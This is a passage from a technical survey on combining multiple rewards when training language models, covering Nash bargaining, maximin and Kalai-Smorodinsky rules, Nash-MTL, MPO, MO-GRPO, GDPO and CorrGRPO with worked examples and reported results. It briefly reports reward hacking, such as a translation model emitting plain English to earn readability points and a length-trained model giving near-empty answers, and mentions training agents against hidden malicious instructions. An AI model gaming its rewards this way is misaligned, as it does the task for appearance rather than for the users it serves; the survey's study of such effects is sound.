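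Estimating the gains makes the weights noisy. If the true gain is 0.1 but batches give 0.05 or 0.15 equally often, the Nash weight is either 20 or 6.7. It averages 13.3 instead of 10, so the noise also inflates the weight on the weakest reward. Under maximin and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, when two gains or fractions are nearly equal, sampling error determines which reward gets the whole step.

### Gains near zero

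If the fallback is the reference model, every gain is zero when training starts, so the Nash weights are infinite. Maximizing the raw product of the gains doesn't help. With two rewards, each gradient is weighted by the other reward's gain, so both weights are zero and the model never updates. If both scores are below the fallback, the weights are negative. Gains of −0.1 and −0.2, for example, give weights of −0.2 and −0.1, so the trainer lowers both scores further.

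The simplest remedy is a floor, such as replacing 1/gᵢ with 1/max(gᵢ, 0.01), which caps the weight at 100. A smoother version appears in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, whose bargaining phase starts exactly at the fallback. It replaces log gᵢ with

log(ε + softplus(gᵢ)), where softplus(g) = (1/κ) · log(1 + exp(κg))

Here ε is a small positive constant, and the experiments, which did not involve language models, use κ = 5. For large gains, softplus(g) is almost equal to g, but for small gains it changes the weights considerably. With a negligible ε, gains of 0.1 and 0.5 get weights of 3.2 and 1.8 instead of 10 and 2. The constant ε matters when a reward is far below its fallback. With ε = 0.001, a gain of −2 gets a weight of only 0.045, so the reward that most needs improvement has almost no influence on training.

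Another option is to add a constant to every score so that no gain can be zero. Zhong and colleagues do this in their theory and note that the choice of constant may change which policy is best. Adding 10 to gains of 0.1 and 0.5 changes the Nash weights to 0.099 and 0.095, which makes the rule almost an equal-weight sum.

All these remedies give up some scale invariance, because the floor or constant is a number in the units of the reward. Dividing the first reward by 100 turns its gain of 0.1 into 0.001, which is below the floor of 0.01. Its weight, converted back to the original units, then falls from 10 to 1. A developer could set each floor as a fraction of that reward's spread under the reference model, so that the floor rescales with the reward.

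### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Scale invariance can also fail when training subtracts the usual penalty, β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose policy A has gains of 0.1 and 0.5, and policy B has gains of 0.2 and 0.6 but a KL divergence 1 higher than A's. With β = 0.1, B's penalty is 0.1 larger than A's.

The raw product is 0.05 for A and 0.12 for B. The difference of 0.07 is smaller than the penalty, so A wins. If we multiply reward 1 by 10, the products become 0.5 and 1.2, and B wins. The change of units has the same effect as dividing β by 10.

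With the logarithm, B's advantage before the penalty is log(0.12/0.05) = 0.88, and it stays the same when a reward is multiplied by 10, since log(1.2/0.5) is also 0.88. Multiplying a reward by c adds log c to every policy's objective, so it doesn't change how B's advantage compares with the penalty. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also remains invariant to rescaling when the penalty is added, because its fractions have no units. Maximin and the sum are not invariant to rescaling even without the penalty.

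The position of the penalty also matters. Xiong and Singh subtract it from each score before aggregating the scores. A gain of 0.5 with a penalty of 0.4 then counts as 0.1. Multiplying the reward by 10 raises this to 5 − 0.4 = 4.6, which is 46 times as much rather than 10 times, so the logarithm no longer removes the change of units.

The logarithm also changes how strongly the penalty acts during training. With gains gᵢ* at the optimum, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

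π_ref(y|x) · exp[(r₁(x, y)/g₁* + … + rₙ(x, y)/gₙ*)/β]

With one reward, this is the ordinary solution with β multiplied by the gain. The penalty therefore gets stronger as the policy's gain increases, so a β that works for a weighted sum may be far too large or too small for the Nash product.

### Bargaining over each step

*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) uses Nash's theorem differently, treating every training step as a separate bargain. Its method, Nash-MTL, was designed for networks that learn several tasks at once. The parties bargain over the update Δ, which can be any parameter change up to a fixed length. The fallback is to make no update. Each party's utility is the improvement in its reward, which for a small update is about vᵢ·Δ, where vᵢ is the gradient of reward i.

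The Nash solution maximizes the sum of log(vᵢ·Δ). A longer update in the same direction helps everyone, so the best one has the full permitted length. At that point the objective's own gradient must be parallel to Δ, since otherwise turning Δ slightly would improve it:

v₁/(v₁·Δ) + … + vₙ/(vₙ·Δ) = λΔ, with λ > 0

The update is therefore a weighted sum of the gradients. Ignoring its overall length, we can set λ = 1, so the weights are αᵢ = 1/(vᵢ·Δ). Substituting Δ = α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ gives one equation for each reward:

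αᵢ · (α₁ vᵢ·v₁ + … + αₙ vᵢ·vₙ) = 1

In matrix form this is GᵀGα = 1/α, where the columns of G are the gradients and the division applies to each entry.

Suppose two gradients are orthogonal, with lengths 1 and 10. Their dot product is zero, which leaves α₁² = 1 and 100α₂² = 1. The weights are 1 and 0.1, so both rewards contribute equally to the direction. The table compares this with the other rules, also for a step of length 1.

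| Rule applied to the step | Improvement in reward 1 | Improvement in reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.10 | 9.95 |
| Nash product | 0.71 | 7.07 |
| Maximin | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.71 | 7.07 |

With two rewards, Nash-MTL scales both gradients to the same length and adds them, even if they conflict. With three or more, its result can differ from a sum of normalized gradients. Suppose two reward models have almost the same gradient, a third is orthogonal to them, and all three gradients have equal length. Adding normalized gradients gives the shared direction about twice the weight of the third, while Nash-MTL gives it about 1.41 times the weight.

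Navon and colleagues consider scale invariance the only one of Nash's axioms that isn't natural for this problem, but they defend it because a large gradient would otherwise dominate. The drawback is that a reward near its maximum can get a large weight even though little remains to be gained. If its gradient shrinks to a length of 0.01 and the gradients are orthogonal, its weight rises to 100. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), which adapts Nash-MTL to GRPO for language models, keeps every weight between a small constant and a fixed maximum.

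Nash-MTL solves a different problem from bargaining over the final policy. Its fallback changes at every step, and its weights depend on the rewards' gradients, not on how much each reward has gained since training began. The two approaches can therefore produce different models. Suppose a model has two parameters, reward 1 is minus the squared distance from (0, 0), and reward 2 is minus the squared distance from (1, 0). Training starts at (1, 1), which is also the fallback for measuring total gains. With very small steps, Nash-MTL reduces both distances at the same rate and stops at (0.71, 0), while the Nash product of total gains is largest at (0.64, 0). Measuring total gains from a different fallback would move the Nash product's maximum without affecting where Nash-MTL stops.

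Navon and colleagues prove that a subsequence of the points Nash-MTL visits converges to a Pareto stationary point, and that with convex losses the whole sequence converges to a Pareto optimal one. Neither result shows that training reaches the point that maximizes the Nash product. The proof assumes that the gradients are linearly independent until training reaches a Pareto stationary point, so it doesn't cover training with exact copies of a reward model.

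The method needs a separate gradient for each reward, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Reusing the weights that combine these gradients for many steps eliminates most of the computing time. On a benchmark where a simulated robot learns ten tasks, Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time and took 40.7 seconds per episode. Recomputing the weights only every 100 steps gave 87% and 7.9 seconds, compared with 49% and 7.3 seconds for ordinary joint training.

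The step-by-step bargain can also give some rewards more bargaining power. In *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game*, Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2023) put exponents pᵢ on the improvements, which changes the condition to GᵀGα = p/α. With orthogonal gradients, exponents of 0.8 and 0.2 make the first reward's contribution only twice as long as the second's, because the weights depend on the square roots of the exponents. They use the method where one task matters and the others only support it, and they adjust the exponents during training to reduce the main task's error on held-out data. A developer could do the same with correctness as the main objective and style rewards in the supporting role.

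### A series of weighted sums

Xiong and Singh return to the final policy and reduce any power mean with p ≤ 1 to a series of weighted-sum problems. They set a target c and consider all score vectors whose power mean is at least c. Training then tries to bring the policy's return vector as close as possible to this target set. Each round works as follows:

1. Average the return vectors of the policies found so far.
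2. Find the nearest point in the target set.
3. Use the differences between that point and the average as weights, rescaled to add up to 1.
4. Find the best policy for the weighted sum with these weights.

For maximin, the target set contains every vector whose scores are all at least c. If c = 1 and the current scores are 0.2 and 0.9, the shortfalls are 0.8 and 0.1. Dividing each shortfall by their sum gives the next weights, 0.89 and 0.11. The final policy picks one of the policies from all the rounds at random.

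The method is sensitive to the choice of c. With c = 10, the shortfalls are 9.8 and 9.1 and the weights are 0.52 and 0.48, so setting the target too high makes maximin close to an equal-weight sum. With c = 0.1, both scores already meet the target, so there is no shortfall left to reduce. Xiong and Singh prove that if c differs from the best achievable minimum by some amount, the policy's smallest score falls below that minimum by at most (√m + 1) times that amount, where m is the number of rewards. For two rewards, the factor is about 2.4.

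In the offline version, the theoretical error shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of rounds and of the number of comparisons. The theory assumes linear rewards. The constant in the online bound grows exponentially with 1/β, so the bound is of little use for training with a weak penalty.

Training a new language model in each round would be expensive. The practical version trains one policy πᵢ per reward and combines them using a known formula. If the weights add up to 1 and every policy used the same reference model and β, the exact solution for the weighted sum is

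π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ × … × πₙ(y|x)^wₙ

This follows from the exponential formula for the best policy, where adding rewards means multiplying probabilities. Changing the weights then requires no training.

Xiong and Singh tested the projection method with Llama 2 7B, seven rounds and p = 0.5. For harmlessness and helpfulness with equal weights, its result was 0.015 from the target set, compared with 0.078 for averaging the parameters of the separate models and 0.103 for the product formula with fixed weights. For harmlessness and humor, the projection method was barely closer than the fixed-weight formula (0.720 against 0.723), and with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 the fixed-weight formula was slightly better. Only the projection method is designed to reach the target set, so comparing distances to that set favors it.

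Training directly on the power mean did much worse, with a distance of 1.314 in the first comparison. That baseline replaced negative scores with zero because the formula requires non-negative numbers. Xiong and Singh suggest that this removed the gradient wherever a score was negative. A missing gradient is also why training on the raw product stalls at the fallback.

### Mixing policies already trained

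Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use the same product formula but search for the maximin weights directly. They first subtract from each reward the quantity β · log E[exp(r/β)], where the average runs over the reference model's responses to the prompt. They then prove that the maximin policy for these adjusted rewards is a product of the single-reward policies, with weights that minimize the average logarithm of

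Z(x) = the sum over all responses y of π₁(y|x)^w₁ × … × πₙ(y|x)^wₙ

The adjustment subtracts the best value each reward could reach alone, after the penalty, which leaves exactly −β · KL(π ‖ πₖ) of reward k's objective. MPO therefore minimizes the policy's largest divergence from any of the single-reward policies πₖ. This is a maximin rule, but it measures each reward's loss from its own best value, while the maximin rule of bargaining theory measures gains over the fallback, so the two can choose different policies.

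The adjustment only subtracts a number for each prompt. This removes the arbitrary zero point but doesn't put the rewards on a shared scale, although Wang and colleagues describe it that way. Multiplying a reward by 10 still makes the policy trained on that reward alone more extreme and changes the result.

Multiplying probabilities favors compromises. Suppose policy 1 gives response A 70% of the time, B 1% and C 29%, and policy 2 gives A 1%, B 70% and C 29%. Choosing between the policies at random gives C 29% of the time. MPO sets both weights to ½ and gives C 63% of the time, because A and B are each very unlikely under one of the policies.

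The algorithm starts with equal weights. At each step, it samples a prompt and several responses from the reference model and estimates how the logarithm of Z changes with each weight. It then multiplies each weight by an exponential factor that lowers Z and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, apart from a bias that is inversely proportional to the number of responses sampled per prompt.

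Wang and colleagues tested MPO on Qwen 2.5 7B with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare the trained model's answers with the reference model's. With β = 0.5, MPO's lowest win rate on the three criteria was 53.1%, against 50.0% for averaging the models' parameters and 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a maximin policy by reinforcement learning. With β = 0.1, the lowest win rates were 46.3%, 44.8% and 44.6% respectively, so even MPO won less than half of its comparisons with the reference model on its weakest criterion. In that run, MPO gave the humor policy almost no weight because the harmlessness policy already scored well on the humor reward.

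The method reduces training, but the system has to keep a separate policy for each reward in memory during use. The product formula applies to whole responses, so multiplying the policies' probabilities one token at a time and rescaling after each token is only an approximation, though it is much easier.

### How much data the rules need

The gains themselves come from reward models fitted to limited data, and one might expect some rules to suffer more from their errors. Zhong and colleagues analyze this for M parties who each supply n comparisons. They assume that:

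- each comparison carries its party's label, and follows the Bradley-Terry formula,
- every reward is a linear function of d known features,
- the parties' reward parameters all lie in a common space of only r dimensions, and vary enough to reveal all of it,
- the compared responses differ in every direction of feature space.

Their method estimates all the rewards together, draws a confidence region around each, and chooses the policy with the highest welfare under the least favorable rewards in those regions. With probability at least 1 − δ, its welfare falls short of the best deterministic policy's by no more than a constant times

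C* · √[(r² + d·r²·log(d)/M + log(M/δ))/n]

C* measures how poorly the data cover the responses that the best policy would give. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The middle term shrinks as parties join, which is the benefit of learning the shared space together. With 1,000 features, 5 shared dimensions and 1,000 parties, the first two terms total about 200, compared with about 1,000 for learning each reward separately. With only two or three reward models, the middle term is larger than d, so the result is useful when there are many groups of users but not when one designer has a short list of objectives.

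Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an error below a constant times C·√(r/n), where C is the largest permitted value of C*. This leaves a gap of about √r even in favorable cases.

The same upper bound holds for the equal-weight sum, the Nash product (as a geometric mean) and maximin, which suggests that none of them needs data at a faster-growing rate than the others. For the Nash product, however, this result relies on the constant added to every reward. Without the constant, if one gain is 0.01 and the other is 1, an error in the smaller gain changes the geometric mean by five times the error, the equal-weight average by half the error and the minimum by exactly the error. Adding 10 to both gains reduces the factor for the geometric mean to 0.52, but it also makes the Nash product behave almost like the sum. The shared rate therefore doesn't show that the Nash product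 is as robust as the other two when gains are close to zero.

In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, the joint method came closer to the best Nash welfare than fitting each party separately or pooling everyone's comparisons. More data improved the separate estimates, but the pooled models remained well below the best Nash welfare even with 3,000 comparisons per party, because one reward model could not represent three clusters.

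### Portfolios

A designer who has not settled on a rule can use the portfolios of Kim and colleagues, described earlier. To guarantee a fraction α of the best possible value for every power mean, their algorithm starts at p = −log(N)/log(1/α), where N is the number of rewards. For two rewards and α = 0.9, this is about −6.6. At this p, the power mean is never more than 1/α times the smallest gain, so the policy that maximizes it also meets the guarantee for maximin and every power mean in between. The algorithm then uses binary search to find how far p can rise before the guarantee might fail, and adds the best policy for that p to the portfolio. It repeats this step until it reaches p = 1.

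The number of policies grows at most in proportion to log(κ)/log(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. All rewards must be positive, and gains near zero make κ very large. Dividing each gain by its best possible value first would make the portfolio independent of the rewards' units. The range would then run from the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule through the Nash product to relative utilitarianism.

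In a simulation of aid to 12 groups of neighborhoods after a disaster, four policies reached 99.8% of the best value for every p tested, but finding them took 43 optimizations. A second method, which repeatedly splits the range of p where coverage looks weakest, reached 92.1% with four optimizations. Each optimization in these experiments only involved choosing from a finite set of trained policies. For a language model, each could require a full training run, so the second method is the more realistic option.

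*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) builds portfolios of language models and accounts for the penalty, but handles only weighted sums. Its algorithm, PALM, lays out a grid of weights, trains a new policy only for grid points that the existing ones cannot be shown to cover, and removes redundant policies at the end. The guaranteed maximum portfolio size is loose. With typical settings of 0.1 and 0.01 for PALM's two tolerances, the maximum is about 560 policies for two rewards and 230,000 for three. In experiments, PALM generally came closer to the best weighted sums than portfolios of the same size with evenly spaced or random weights.

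A set of policies that includes the best one for every weighted sum of the rewards may not include the best one for a bargaining rule. If the Pareto front is the straight line between gains of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two end policies are enough to reach the best total for any weights, but both have a Nash product of zero. If only average scores matter, the developer can choose randomly between the two policies without further training, and can calculate the best probabilities for any of the three bargaining rules from the policies' measured return vectors.

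## Experiments on reward scale and normalisation

When GRPO uses several rewards, trainers usually add the scores and then divide the total by its standard deviation, so each reward's scale still affects its influence on the total. Experiments on this practice show how the lack of scale invariance harms training and whether restoring it helps.

### The reward with the largest spread

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculated how closely the advantage follows each reward in a very large group of responses. For reward i, the correlation is

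corr(rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + cᵢ) / (σᵢ · σ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i within the group, σ is the standard deviation of the total reward, and cᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards.

If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their variances add up to 26, so the standard deviation of their sum, σ, is 5.10. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second, so training optimises the second almost entirely. Dividing by σ doesn't help, because it shrinks every response's total by the same factor. Multiplying the first reward by 5 would make both correlations 0.71.

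The imbalance is worse when the rewards conflict. If their correlation is −0.5, the total variance is 21 and the first reward's correlation with the advantage is −0.33, so training tends to make responses that score well on the first reward less likely. With these standard deviations, the first reward's correlation with the advantage becomes negative when the correlation between the rewards falls below −0.2.

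### Normalizing before adding

MO-GRPO calculates a separate advantage for each reward and adds the results:

A_j = the sum over rewards i of (rᵢⱼ − mean of reward i) / σᵢ

In the example, each reward has a correlation of 0.71 with this advantage if the two rewards are uncorrelated, and 0.50 if the correlation between them is −0.5. The method is also scale invariant.

Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of 50 options and receives noisy rewards. Each option had one underlying value, and three rewards were made by adding noise to it with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The second reward also subtracted a tenth of the first. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. All three rewards rank the options in the same order on average, so the test shows that a very noisy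 reward can interfere with learning from clearer ones, but it doesn't show how to resolve a conflict between rewards.

In the translation experiments, the researchers trained three small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, using two conflicting rewards, one for translation quality and one for readability. Under GRPO, the Llama model's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its translation quality fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of its outputs were simple English sentences, which scored well on readability because they contain no difficult Japanese words. Under MO-GRPO, quality rose to 0.66 and readability to 0.69. When GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's output with the untrained model's, it preferred the GRPO model's 35.6% of the time and the MO-GRPO model's 68.8% of the time.

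MO-GRPO also had the higher win rate with the other two models, 76.8% to 66.0% for Sarashina and 88.8% to 53.0% for Qwen. The Qwen result is hard to interpret because neither of its training scores had moved by more than 0.01, so the two rewards barely captured whatever the judge preferred.

Repairing the faulty reward worked almost as well as normalizing. When Llama translated into Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% of the MO-GRPO model's. After the researchers added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, these rates fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and their win rates according to the judge were 71.5% and 74.0%, respectively.

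A third experiment combined a general preference model that tends to favor long answers with a reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's preference score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome for two opposed and equally important rewards. The result also shows a limit of the method, because if two rewards are exact opposites within a group, their normalized scores cancel and the policy learns nothing from that group.

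### Rewards that are only 0 or 1

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, normalizes each reward in the same way but addresses a different problem. Suppose a group has two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response earns both rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 in that case, so earning both rewards produces a stronger signal. A final normalization over the whole training batch keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards.

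Liu and colleagues also give an example with three responses, where the first two earn only reward 1 and the third earns only reward 2. Each response's rewards add up to 1, so GRPO gives all three zero advantage, and they write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. Each reward does produce non-zero advantages on its own, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so they sum to zero under GDPO too.

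Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, apply GDPO to continuous rewards for image captions. They prove that if the other responses stay fixed, a response's GRPO advantage depends only on the total of its own scores. They treat this as lost information, but a designer who has chosen the units and weights carefully wants responses with equal totals to count equally.

Rewards with the same range can have different spreads. If 90% of responses keep to a length limit and 50% are correct, 0-or-1 rewards for length and correctness have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5. GDPO then gives length 1.67 times the weight of correctness.

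The table shows some of the main results from Liu and colleagues. The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs. The mathematics test used one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens.

| Test | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
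| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

GDPO improved on GRPO in every row, but in mathematics the improvement was mainly that models lost less accuracy from shortening their answers. On some easier benchmarks, GRPO was slightly more accurate. With three rewards for code, programs from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its answers exceeded the length limit less often. Even with separate normalization, a reward that is much easier to earn can still dominate early in training.

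Dividing a reward by its standard deviation removes its scale, so a designer cannot make the reward count for more by doubling it. Liu and colleagues therefore apply weights to the normalised advantages.

### Changing only the denominator

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, object to a different effect of scale. In ordinary GRPO, the standard deviation of the total determines how strongly each prompt's group affects training, and the reward with the largest spread dominates it. CorrGRPO keeps the plain total in the numerator but replaces the denominator with

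√(the sum of the correlations between all pairs of rewards)

The sum includes each reward's correlation of 1 with itself and counts every other pair twice. For the two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations 1 and 5, the denominator is √2, or 1.41, instead of 5.10. Every advantage becomes 3.6 times as large, but the order of the responses and the correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 stay the same. Hu and colleagues prove that each group's update changes in length but not direction.

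CorrGRPO therefore doesn't make the trade-off scale invariant. It also lacks an invariance that GRPO has, since multiplying all the rewards by 10 leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged but makes CorrGRPO's ten times as large. Its benefit is that it preserves the weights a designer has built into the rewards.

This worked well for code generation, where the designers had weighted seven rewards from 0.05 for correct formatting to 0.60 for passing every test. With a 7B Qwen model, the average pass rate over four benchmarks was 47.3% for GRPO, 48.9% for GDPO and 51.5% for CorrGRPO. CorrGRPO also had the highest average for the three smaller models. However, adding CorrGRPO's denominator to GDPO lowered the average from 48.9% to 48.2%.

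Hu and colleagues also trained agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. On Agent Security Bench, a 7B model's combined score for usefulness and security fell from 42.0% to 31.4% under GRPO but rose to 47.9% under CorrGRPO.

These results suggest that removing the scale of the rewards is not always an improvement, especially if someone chose that scale for a reason. But CorrGRPO also makes the updates smaller, which may account for some of the improvement. The total reward for code runs from 0 to 1.5, so its standard deviation is normally below 1, while CorrGRPO's denominator is usually above 1. Hu and colleagues found that the policy often kept more of its randomness under CorrGRPO, which fits this explanation.

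### When the spread is mostly noise

Dividing by the standard deviation assumes that differences in score reflect differences in quality. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, treat each score as a response's true quality plus random error. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.3. On one prompt, the responses' true quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, so 90% of the variance in scores is noise. On another, true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1, and only 8% is noise. Advantages on the second prompt are about 3.3 times as large before the division. Dividing gives both prompts the same influence, even though the scores on the first are mostly noise.

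Li and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and a learned reward model for quality. Removing the division raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing prompts from another benchmark. In mathematics, where a program checks the answers and the reward has no noise, the division made little difference.

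Removing the division had the opposite effect in the tool-calling experiments of Liu and colleagues. Accuracy fell only from 30.2% to 29.3%, but the share of answers in the correct format fell from 76.3% to zero. They attribute this to unstable training. The different reward ranges probably also contributed, since the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When all the responses in a group are equally wrong, the division magnifies their differences in format reward, which otherwise remain small.

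Normalizing each reward separately is even riskier when the reward models are noisy. If every answer to a question about baking bread is safe, the safety scores differ only by noise. MO-GRPO and GDPO would still scale them to the same spread as the helpfulness scores, so about half the signal from that prompt would be meaningless. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when reward models differ in reliability. A minimum value for each standard deviation would limit the damage, but it would weaken scale invariance in the same way as a floor on the Nash weights.

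### A scale-invariant sum

A sum of normalized rewards is scale invariant, as are the Nash product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but it is not a substitute for either. In the earlier example with three responses, A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 1) and C scores (0.4, 0.4). Both rewards have the same standard deviation in this group, so normalizing leaves their weights equal. A and B each get an advantage of 0.13, and C gets −0.26. Training therefore makes C less likely, although both bargaining rules choose it when applied to single responses.

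The Nash weights depend on each reward's gain over the fallback. Normalization uses no fallback and gives a reward more weight when its scores are close together, regardless of how well the policy does on that reward.

Its closest counterpart in theory is relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives this rule from weakened versions of the axioms in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow's independence axiom requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens relax it so that the strength of people's preferences can matter. They quote Arrow's observation that we can measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another only by bringing in further options. A rule that infers strength of preference from scores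 without units must therefore let other options affect the result.

### How other responses change the weights

The same dependence appears within a single GRPO group. Suppose a group contains response A, which scores (4, 1), response B, which scores (2, 2), and a third response that is worse than both. The table shows the sums for A and B, first with each reward normalized by its standard deviation and then with each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

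| Third response | A, normalized | B, normalized | A, rescaled | B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | 0.83 | 1.28 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| (0, −3) | 1.38 | 0.76 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

A third response that does very badly on one reward increases that reward's spread and so reduces its weight. B therefore leads in the first row and A in the last, although the scores of A and B never change and neither method would choose the third response. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) points out the same sensitivity to dominated options in relative utilitarianism. The Nash product with a fixed fallback is unaffected. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is also unaffected in this case, because it uses only the best scores on the two rewards, which are 4 and 2 in every row.

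Dividing by the standard deviation is less stable than rescaling to a common range. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) describes a weaker axiom from Dhillon and Mertens, which applies only to redundant options, meaning those that everyone values the same as some gamble over the others. An exact copy of a response is redundant. If the group contains A, B and (0, 0), sampling B a second time leaves both ranges unchanged, so the rescaled sums of A and B stay tied at 1.50. But it changes the standard deviations, which puts A ahead with a normalized sum of 0.96, compared with 0.78 for B.

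These effects do not average out over many groups, because the mix of responses changes as the policy improves. Once training has eliminated most of the unhelpful answers, the helpfulness scores are closer together and helpfulness gets more weight, so the objective changes unintentionally during training.

Philosophers have studied the same problem in asking how someone who is unsure which moral theory is right should compare the theories' verdicts. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* recommends giving every theory the same variance, which dividing by the standard deviation does. But it warns against normalizing separately within each set of options, because any such method can produce circular preferences.

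Normalising each reward within a GRPO group before summing can produce cyclic preferences. In a group of two responses, each normalised reward is 0.71 for the response it scores higher and −0.71 for the other, so the sum amounts to a majority vote among the rewards. If three rewards rank three responses in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

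The paper's remedy is to normalize over all the choices a person expects to face. Ichihara and colleagues tried something similar for translation. They measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once on an older dataset, then kept them fixed. This also prevented the reward hacking, and the results were only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. Dividing by fixed standard deviations gives a weighted sum with constant weights, so irrelevant responses can no longer change the ranking. But a developer who rescales a reward has to measure the statistics again, and they have to suit the training data. Ichihara and colleagues found that the statistics differed between types of text in other translation datasets, which made learning unstable.

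## Training experiments that compare the rules

Normalizing rewards changes their weights in a sum, but a developer can also replace the sum with another rule. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Yining Lu and Meng Jiang used the same procedure to train language models with nine combination methods. Five work on the scores: an equal-weight sum, smooth Tchebycheff, a Lagrangian method that maximizes one reward while keeping the others above minimum levels, and two methods that adjust the weights during training (dynamic reward weighting and PAMA). The other four, Nash-MTL, MGDA, GradNorm and FAMO, come from multi-task learning.

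None of the nine methods implements the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule or maximizes the Nash product of total gains. Nash-MTL applies Nash bargaining to each training step instead. Smooth Tchebycheff comes closest to maximin. In this version, the ideal value for each reward is the highest score seen so far, and weights grow fastest for the rewards whose averages are furthest below their ideal values. All the rewards run from 0 to 1, so once the highest score seen for every reward is 1, the method approximates policy-level maximin on the raw scores.

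### Accuracy, clarity and brevity

The main experiments used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with 300 for training and 100 for testing. Simple programs scored each response 0 or 1 on accuracy, clarity and conciseness. A response earned a point for accuracy if its final answer was correct, for clarity if it marked its answer and showed visible steps (such as numbered points or words like "first" and "then"), and for conciseness if it was shorter than the average of all responses sampled so far in that training run. Lu and Jiang avoided learned reward models because errors in those models would add noise. This isolates the effect of the combination rule, but provides little evidence about how the rules perform when scores are faulty.

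They say that a reward suffers interference if it meets two conditions:

- It falls from its peak by more than 15% of its observed range, and by more than a noise threshold based on its typical change between evaluations.
- At least one other reward improves after that peak.

They chose 15% after seeing that runs trained on accuracy alone lost at most 11% of their range, while comparable runs on all three rewards lost 23% to 45%.

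The paper tested the nine methods and one of its own, COVER, on three small models. Interference appeared in 19 of the 30 runs and depended more on the base model than on the rule. Eighteen of the 19 were on two versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, and accuracy was always the reward that fell. On Qwen3 1.7B, only the equal-weight sum showed interference. Switching the training algorithm to GRPO hardly changed which models were affected.

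On the base version of Qwen2.5, smooth Tchebycheff and the Lagrangian method finished with the highest accuracy, 0.44, compared with 0.42 for COVER, but their responses were three to four times as long as COVER's. Each figure comes from a single training run, and with 100 test problems the sampling error on an accuracy of 0.44 is about five points. The two-point difference in accuracy is within that error, but the difference in length is large enough to take seriously.

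Lu and Jiang also trained the same model on each reward alone, to check whether combining the rewards caused the loss of accuracy. The table gives averages over three runs, except in the row for the model before training.

| Trained on | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 1.000 | 989 |
| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
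| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

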